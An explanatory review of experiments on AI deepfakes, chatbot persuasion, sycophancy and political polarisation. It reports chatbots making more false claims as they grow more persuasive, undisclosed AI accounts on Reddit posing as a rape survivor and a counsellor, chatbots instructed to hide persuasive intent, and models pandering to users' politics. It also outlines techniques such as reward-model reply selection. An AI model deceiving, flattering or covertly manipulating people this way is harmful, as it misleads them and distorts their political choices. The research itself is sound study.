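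People do worse in tests with newer video generators. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans watched clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were real and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and participants classified 62.5% correctly. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers classified historical, film and nature clips with 60% accuracy, but they recognised only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from a written description, which is worse than guessing.

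Missing sound could account for much of the difference between the earlier detection rate of 86% and the newer rates of about 60%. Both of the newer studies played their clips without sound, and participants in the presidential experiment scored only 64% on silent video, even with older technology. The newer clips also lacked a familiar politician whose manner viewers know, which could explain much of the difference too.

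Confidence may also affect how widely clips spread. Participants in the everyday-scenes study predicted their own average score almost exactly but overrated themselves relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were more confident in individual judgements than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips with family or friends. This is a correlation, and Xue and colleagues used harmless subjects such as health and entertainment, so the finding may not apply to political video.

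### Whether deepfakes do more damage than text

A deepfake can fool people without being more persuasive than a written lie. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make deepfakes of political scandals that never happened. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, over 40% of a representative American sample believed the scandals, but text headlines and audio recordings were about as convincing. The videos worsened attitudes towards the person shown about as much as other fake news or an attack ad did.

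Other experiments had different results. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of this research, describes two experiments in which people found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text. But Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a deepfake of a Dutch politician persuaded people no better than the words alone. They suggest that results conflict partly because most experiments test only a handful of videos, which vary widely in quality and content. There is currently no good reason to assume that video is always more dangerous than text.

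Still images can also make false claims more believable. Groh and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to believe a claim when it came with a photograph, even though the photograph offered no evidence for it. An image generator can supply such pictures for any story, and they needn't show a faked event.

Deepfakes can also harm their targets when viewers don't believe them. In one experiment in the review, attitudes towards a politician worsened even though viewers did not rate the deepfake as credible. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told people before they watched a deepfake that it was fake.

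Their first two experiments used a deepfake that looked like a secret recording of a local official, "John Carter", admitting to a bribe. Carter was fictional, and the researchers had swapped one actor's face for another's. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. In the first experiment, 53% of those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12% in the control group. Even among the 52 people who accepted that the video was a deepfake, 54% did so.

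In the second experiment, 86% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47% of those who had read the specific warning. In the third, a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, and the warning reduced the corresponding share from 88% to 56%. The warnings substantially reduced the effect, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on the confession.

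That remainder may be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants knew nothing else about Carter, whereas voters usually have other information about a real politician. Some participants may also have accepted the confession as true within the researchers' story. The groups in the second experiment were small, with 34 to 40 people watching each version of the deepfake.

### The liar's dividend and trust in true content

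In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from calling true reports false. They presented stories about real political scandals with hypothetical responses from the politician involved. Some responses appealed to uncertainty, such as "nobody can tell what is real any more". Others tried to rally supporters against opponents who had supposedly invented the story.

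Both kinds of response raised support for the politician among Democrats and Republicans alike. Williamson's research brief on the same experiments, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, reports that falsely calling a story fake protected politicians better than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The false claims did not change general trust in the media.

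False claims that a real video is fake may work better in future. Schiff and colleagues published their results before Sora 2 and Veo 3 appeared, when people had better grounds for trusting footage. Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled some real videos as deepfakes in their experiments. In the bribery experiment, 90% of viewers judged Carter guilty on the strength of the real video when they saw no warning, compared with 66% of those shown the false label. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, and the drop in average guilt ratings was not statistically significant. The label appeared to come from the platform, and viewers might be less likely to believe the same claim from a politician with something to hide.

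Deepfakes may also make people doubt what they see without deceiving them. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* describes an experiment in which viewers watched a fake Barack Obama insult Donald Trump. People who saw a deceptively edited version were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than people who saw the full video, which explains the trick, but they were much more likely to be unsure. The review of deepfake research cites this experiment as evidence that such videos promote mistrust of news and social media. That is compatible with the result on politicians' false denials, since watching a fake is different from hearing a politician complain about one.

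Viewers of the newer AI clips also mistook some real footage for AI. Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias towards calling videos synthetic, but their averages don't show one. Half the clips were AI, and viewers labelled slightly less than half of all clips as AI (about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones). The suspicion was concentrated in real nature footage, which they judged correctly only 48% of the time.

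General warnings can add to such doubts. In the bribery experiment, some participants read only a reminder that deepfake videos exist. The reminder did not make them significantly more likely to think the video they watched was fake, whether or not it was. But it lowered their belief in Carter's guilt even when the video was real, from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against using general warnings.

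## Experiments with AI in conversation

Unlike an article or a video, a chatbot can respond to the person it is trying to persuade. Since 2025, researchers have run several large experiments to find out how much this adds to its persuasiveness. In most, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, exchange text messages with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. The control group typically chats with a model about something unrelated.

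### Size, training, prompts and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. In three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers collected 76,977 responses, but many people took part more than once. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a summary of the published article, gives the number of individuals as 42,357. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

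Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points in conversation and about 7 with a message, and the gap for GPT-4o was similar. Argyle and colleagues, however, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The later experiments were large enough to reliably detect a gap of 3 or 4 points, so their results are probably more trustworthy.

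The researchers then varied the models and their instructions:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 |
| Further training on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) |
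| Instructions to argue with facts, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave all the models the same post-training, the further training that gives a finished model a certain behaviour. Among the companies' own finished models, size was a poor guide to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, although both are probably much larger. It is probably about the same size as the other version of GPT-4o tested, so the difference in persuasiveness between the two most likely comes from post-training. That difference is slightly bigger than the gain the researchers would expect from 100 times as much computing power.

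A propagandist could copy the researchers' method of picking replies. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved, so that it could predict the change in opinion from the conversation so far. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9.

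In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. This is true of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had a persuasive effect of 8.6 points, but the March 2025 version was still more persuasive than the small models. Training a small model this way is also not easy, because it requires tens of thousands of conversations with a measured change of opinion at the end, which influence operators rarely have. The UK AI Security Institute withheld most of the transcripts from a later study, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects could help someone train such a model.

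Personal details added little, never more than one point, whether the researchers put a participant's views and reasons into the prompt, trained the chatbot on personalised conversations, or gave the reward model nine further details such as age and party. Such details may matter less for a chatbot than for a leaflet, since people tell the chatbot what they think during the conversation.

Vargiu and Nai report an estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who disagreed at the start. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the best combinations, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit for the technology they had than to a typical result.

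### Information density and accuracy

The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

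Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, but with only eight strategies the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. More convincing evidence comes from a separate analysis of all the experimental conditions, in which information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

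Changes that made the chatbots more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. A model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, a lenient threshold that 81% of them met. With instructions to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual rate.

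Falsehood may be a by-product of this method rather than the reason it works. A model that has to produce many supporting claims quickly will probably run out of accurate ones. The researchers tested whether falsehood itself helps by telling one model to make information up, which did not significantly increase its persuasive effect. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. In an analysis of all the conditions, which is better evidence, false claims gave no extra benefit once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

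Further training on successful conversations made the open models' claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable. But persuaders seem to face no penalty for getting things wrong. In a later experiment with human and AI persuaders, the share of false claims barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied (0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as true ones were. An honest campaign could use the same technique to teach voters something, but voters would have trouble telling it apart from a dishonest one.

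### Conversations about candidates

People may be less willing to change their preferred candidate than their opinion about a policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that campaigned in real elections. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model randomly assigned to support either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be polite, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

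According to Vargiu and Nai, the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The effect was larger among the candidate's opponents. AIhub reports that chatbots supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. People who already agreed with the chatbot hardly moved, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by up to 10 points. The effect on the Massachusetts ballot measure also reached double digits, which fits the older finding that ordinary campaigning works better on ballot measures.

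David Rand, one of the senior authors, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that effects of this size could sway a significant proportion of voting decisions. That depends on how much the voters affected liked Harris to begin with. A four-point rise in liking for her may change the vote of a Trump supporter who starts at 48, but one who starts at 10 will still vote for Trump. For the same reason, Vargiu and Nai's comparison with the effect of political advertising on vote choice mixes two measures, liking for a candidate and vote choice.

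A month later, about a third of the effect remained. In the experiments on 707 issues, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after the same interval. Both results suggest that some participants had changed their minds and weren't just being agreeable to a researcher.

Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, ahead of emotional appeals and direct calls to vote. They also tested a chatbot that was barred from using facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) points out that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation generally, which would exaggerate the importance of facts.

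Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in every country and across different models, chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning candidates, even though all had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models contain more information supporting one side than the other. A campaign could therefore unintentionally spread falsehoods by asking a model to make the best case for its candidate.

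### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Comparing chatbots with ads tested in older experiments is risky because the participants and questions differ. Chen and colleagues tested both in one experiment. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans and assigned each to one of two issues. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Participants assigned to it watched an unrelated video, watched a campaign ad of 30 to 60 seconds, or talked to one of four chatbots. The ad raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average.

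The ad on the other issue, a higher minimum wage, appeared as a blank page because of a technical fault. The researchers instead used a result from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. By that comparison, the chatbots reduced support for the increase by 13.6 points, and the ad reduced it by 5.9.

The 13.5-point effect of a single ad is far larger than tests of presidential ads have found, so the chatbots' lead over the ads is more useful than the total effects. Even that lead comes from comparing unequal amounts of material, since the median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, while the ad lasted a minute at most. A campaign would usually find it easier to get people to watch the ad.

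In November 2025 the researchers tested four newer or still current models on another 6,157 people, with the model always arguing against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was similar in the first experiment, with a Claude model at the top and Grok at or near the bottom. A chatbot declined to persuade someone only once across the two experiments. The chatbots had larger effects when they argued for the more liberal position, but people with different starting views heard different arguments, so this difference may reflect the participants more than the models.

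The researchers also reused the instructions that had worked best in the experiments on 707 issues, which told the models to argue with facts. On average, these instructions no longer made the models more persuasive. They may have helped the Claude models and Grok slightly, but they reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In the transcripts, suggesting an action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association with persuasion, while named sources and statistics had no significant association. Persuasion may have led to the suggestions rather than the reverse, since a chatbot might suggest action mainly to people who are already starting to agree.

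These results weaken the advice to "use facts" more than the idea that information density makes a chatbot persuasive. Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a chatbot cited sources and numbers, not how many claims it made. Newer models may also make many claims without being told to.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with stronger human competition. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people in the UK took part in 18,978 text conversations with either a person or an AI model, without knowing which. The AI models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. On ten policy issues, the models were told to argue with facts. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

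| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues, a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | 8 more hours, with coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

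The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made more claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasion was not statistically significant. No individual debater or layperson had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

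The AI lost its lead when the researchers held one version of it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants felt that it had taught them less and argued less strongly, but they also found it more human.

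In a covert campaign, a persona posing as an ordinary voter would look suspicious if it sent 300 words one second after each reply. If it writes at a believable length and speed, it may lose most of the AI's advantage over a skilled person, though it would still perform about as well as a coached debater and cost much less. Chatbots that people know to be chatbots are more likely to keep the full advantage, because long, instant answers seem normal from them.

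The conditions also favored the AI in some ways. The canvassers usually work on behalf of causes for a fundraising firm, and typing to strangers may not show how persuasive they are in person or by voice. The human persuaders could not paste text, nor could they type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff with prepared answers might narrow the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues note that friends and doctors, whom people already trust, may be harder to beat than strangers.

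### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

People can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, so another experiment in the same study gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence, both compared with an unrelated chat.

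*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The researchers instructed the chatbots to hide that they were trying to persuade, and explained this to participants afterwards.

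In September 2025, the conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. Participants also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In March 2026, with new instructions for the chatbots and partly different petitions, the increase in signing was 19.7 percentage points.

The chatbots changed both opinions and behaviour, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of models and conversation types, and the correlation between their effects on support for the petition and their effects on signing it was 0.05. The second compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. These figures alone don't rule out a real relationship. With only eight strategies, an observed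 correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.6 to 0.8.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but the least effective way to get signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points. A chatbot that could choose freely among all the methods did best, at 23.7 points. How much participants felt they had learned was closely related to how much their opinions changed, but unrelated to whether they signed.

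The likely reason is that the two outcomes involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already did. Political scientists likewise distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot that is good at getting supporters to act. But signing a petition in the middle of a survey is easy, and it may be weak evidence that a chatbot can get someone to vote weeks later.

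### The undisclosed test on Reddit

To test AI persuasion outside the artificial setting of a survey, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the commenter a "delta". The accounts left more than 1,700 comments without telling anyone that a model had written them. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the test, another model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to them.

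In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. Personalised comments earned deltas about 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with roughly 3% for human comments, so personalisation again added almost nothing.

The forum's moderators learned of the test only after it had ended and made it public in April 2025. They complained that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, profiled them, and broken the forum's rules on AI comments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the test morally and legally wrong, and the company threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed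 not to publish.

The claimed results are the closest thing to evidence about covert AI persuasion among people who were not paid to listen, but they are weak. The human comments were not randomly assigned, and many were probably casual remarks rather than serious attempts to persuade. The invented life stories may account for some of the effect, and the forum attracts people who are willing to change their minds. Without a published paper, other researchers have little to check.

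### Paid attention, one voice and short follow-ups

Participants in the survey experiments had agreed to take part for pay. In the study of 707 issues, they averaged seven turns, although they could have stopped after two for the same fee. This suggests that people who have started talking to a political chatbot may be willing to continue, but it doesn't show how many would start. Participants mostly came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and people who avoid such studies may be harder to persuade.

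Each participant in these experiments heard only one side's case before the final question. In an election, a voter would also see opposing ads, follow the news, talk to relatives and perhaps consult a rival chatbot. An opposing chatbot might cancel much of the effect, or the chatbot that made more claims might be more persuasive, regardless of which was right.

Most of the effects were also measured within minutes of the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their policy debates, 5 to 10 months after the debates. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

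An effect of 1.9 points from one conversation many months earlier is still notable and hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But a campaign that wanted the full effect on election day would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, or talk to them repeatedly. Researchers don't yet know whether further conversations would add to the effect of the first, only restore it, or annoy people enough to undo it.

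## Does AI widen or narrow political divisions?

A chatbot that changes people's minds can narrow or widen political divisions, depending on whose views change and in which direction. Most persuasion experiments report an average effect, which doesn't show whether the two sides moved closer together or further apart. Suppose two parties have the same number of supporters, who each rate a policy from 0 to 100.

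| What happens | Party A's average | Party B's average | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any campaign | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Only opponents warm to the policy | 40 | 70 | 55 | 30 |
| Everyone warms to it equally | 35 | 75 | 55 | 40 |
| Only supporters warm to it | 30 | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| Each side moves outward | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

An average effect of 5 points can leave the gap between the two political sides narrower, unchanged or wider. If each side moves 5 points away from the other, the gap grows by 10 points, but an experiment that reports only the average will show no effect.

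The earlier persuasion experiments found both effects. Chatbots that campaigned for a candidate narrowed the gap between the two sides' views, because they mostly moved that candidate's opponents. But Bai and colleagues' short AI messages on smoking and guns worked best on people who already leaned towards the policy, which widens the gap. Neither result shows how the two sides feel about each other.

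### Why a government might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out which opinions a ruling elite, such as a government, would want the public to hold if it could change them cheaply. The public chooses between two policies, and the elite can enact the one it wants only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to shift opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Because circumstances change, the elite doesn't know which policy it will want next time.

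Under these rules, an elite can gain by weakening a large majority's support for a policy the elite currently wants. Suppose that getting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 10*x*². The elite wants policy 1, which 70% of people support, but there is a 50% chance that it will want policy 0 in the next and final period. If it does nothing now, switching later would mean moving 20% of the public at a cost of 0.4, so the expected cost is 0.2. If it spends 0.04 now to reduce support to about 63%, the expected cost of switching later falls to 0.09, for a total of 0.13.

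If persuasion cost four times as much, the elite in this example would do better to leave opinion unchanged. Kunievsky proves more generally that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and moves it towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

Competition between elites can reverse this. Kunievsky's second version has two elites that always want opposite policies and take turns in power. An evenly divided public is easy for the rival to win over, so the elite in power may prefer to build a majority so large that overturning it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. If the policy is worth 1 and moving a share *x* of the public costs 40*x*², a majority of about 66% is safe. At 10*x*², the elite needs about 82%, and below 4*x*² even unanimous support is not safe. Kunievsky's numerical solutions for longer contests show the same pattern, in which rivalry can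 keep the public united while persuasion costs are high, but opinion converges on an even split once they fall far enough.

In the model, "polarisation" means only how evenly opinion is split. A public that divides 50–50 over a minor tax rule counts as fully polarised, however well the two halves get along. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it until someone moves it again, whereas most of the effect of an AI conversation disappears within months. It also assumes that only the elite in power can persuade anyone, whereas real oppositions campaign all the time. Kunievsky identifies a possible motive for dividing the public, but offers no evidence that any government has acted on it.

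### Simulated social networks

Researchers also study polarisation by filling an artificial social network with agents run by language models. Each agent has a persona, reads posts, shares some of them and decides whom to follow. Researchers can change the platform's rules, which real companies seldom let them do. These networks tend to split along party lines, but *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) found that the split depends heavily on how researchers write the personas.

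The researchers used a Twitter-like platform that Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built for *Can We Fix Social Media?*, and gave 500 agents personas based on respondents to a large 2020 American election survey. A persona might include "You are a strong Democrat" and a list of people and groups the agent loves or hates. With the full personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party. The researchers then removed the love and hate lists and the party labels but kept each agent's ideology and main political concerns. The share of ties between the parties rose towards the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter, although Democratic agents reached that level only after the researchers also removed the line about the agents' 2020 vote.

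No version of the personas matched all the real-world figures. With the full personas, the gap between agents' feelings towards the two parties was 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing the love and hate lists corrected the gap but left the network as segregated as before. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the mismatch begins with the survey, which asks everyone for a position on everything, including subjects they rarely think about. The persona then turns each answer into a standing instruction. The researchers also told half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. This didn't reduce political division, but as the researchers removed political statements, the agents increasingly divided over soccer.

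Simulations can also err in the opposite direction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated political discussions often drift towards agreement, and attributes this mainly to training language models to be helpful assistants. If the same method can produce near-total segregation or unrealistic agreement depending on the set-up, its results are a poor basis for predicting how AI content will affect a real country. They may be more informative about how AI-run accounts would treat each other.

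### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots could widen divisions without anyone intending it by telling people what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If Democrats and Republicans each consult a chatbot that agrees with them, both sides could become more extreme.

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt their answers to a user's politics. Other language models played users with different politics, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest with extreme personas. Real users may reveal their politics less clearly than the simulated ones, and the test couldn't show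 whether such answers change anyone's opinion.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on how sycophantic chatbots affect people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, another with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to challenge them. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

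*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary model had no significant effect on extremity, so the experiments are better evidence of what a chatbot could do with the wrong instructions than of what chatbots normally do.

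The third experiment tested flattery and facts separately. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. That fits the finding that factual claims account for much of chatbots' persuasive effect. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so they may not notice when a chatbot gives them only the facts that suit them.

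Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found almost the opposite in a broader experiment. Each of 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give away or whether to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then made a final choice either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push those choices apart.

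A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than having no conversation. This is probably because even a biased adviser mentions some things the user hadn't thought of. New considerations should matter most for unfamiliar choices, and many of the 30 tasks were economic puzzles on which people have no party line. Views on gun control are more settled, and people have probably already heard the main counter-arguments.

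The two studies also appear to conflict on what users want. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them, but Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings can both be true if people like some agreement but find too much unhelpful. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy, which gives some reason to doubt that competition for users will make the problem steadily worse.

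### Chatbots with a partisan slant

A chatbot can also favour one side regardless of who is asking. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

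Participants moved towards the chatbot's position even when it went against their own party's, and recognising its slant didn't reduce the effect. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

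These results suggest that if everyone used the same slanted chatbot, the two parties would move closer together, though towards a position that the chatbot's maker had chosen. The gap could widen if each party's supporters used a chatbot that favoured their own side, but the evidence for this is more mixed. In another task, participants asked a chatbot about obscure topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The liberal chatbot turned Democrats further against these topics than the neutral one did. The conservative chatbot didn't significantly increase Republicans' support, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

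The obscure topics probably made opinions easier to move, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Even so, a slanted chatbot seems to influence people on both sides. Slanted chatbots may differ from slanted news because people can avoid a newspaper whose politics they dislike, but they may ask a chatbot about covenant marriage without knowing that it is slanted.

### Hostile posts

Insults and accusations can make people dislike the other party without changing their views on policy. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effect of such posts on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). *Science* published the work in 2025.

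The 1,256 participants, all American X users, installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post in their feeds for eight warning signs, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. For a week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more to others'. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

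People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-run trend in American affective polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder, so the true effects could be very small. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers the researchers wanted.

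An average of only 11 extra hostile posts a day cooled people's feelings. The AI in this experiment only sorted posts that were already on X. A propagandist could use a language model to write such posts in any quantity, and they would probably have a similar effect on people who read them, but the propagandist would still have to get them into people's feeds. Hostile posts already made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention, so AI-written ones might replace human ones.

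### AI as an opponent or mediator

A chatbot can also play a member of the other party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot in September 2025. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either the participant's own party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

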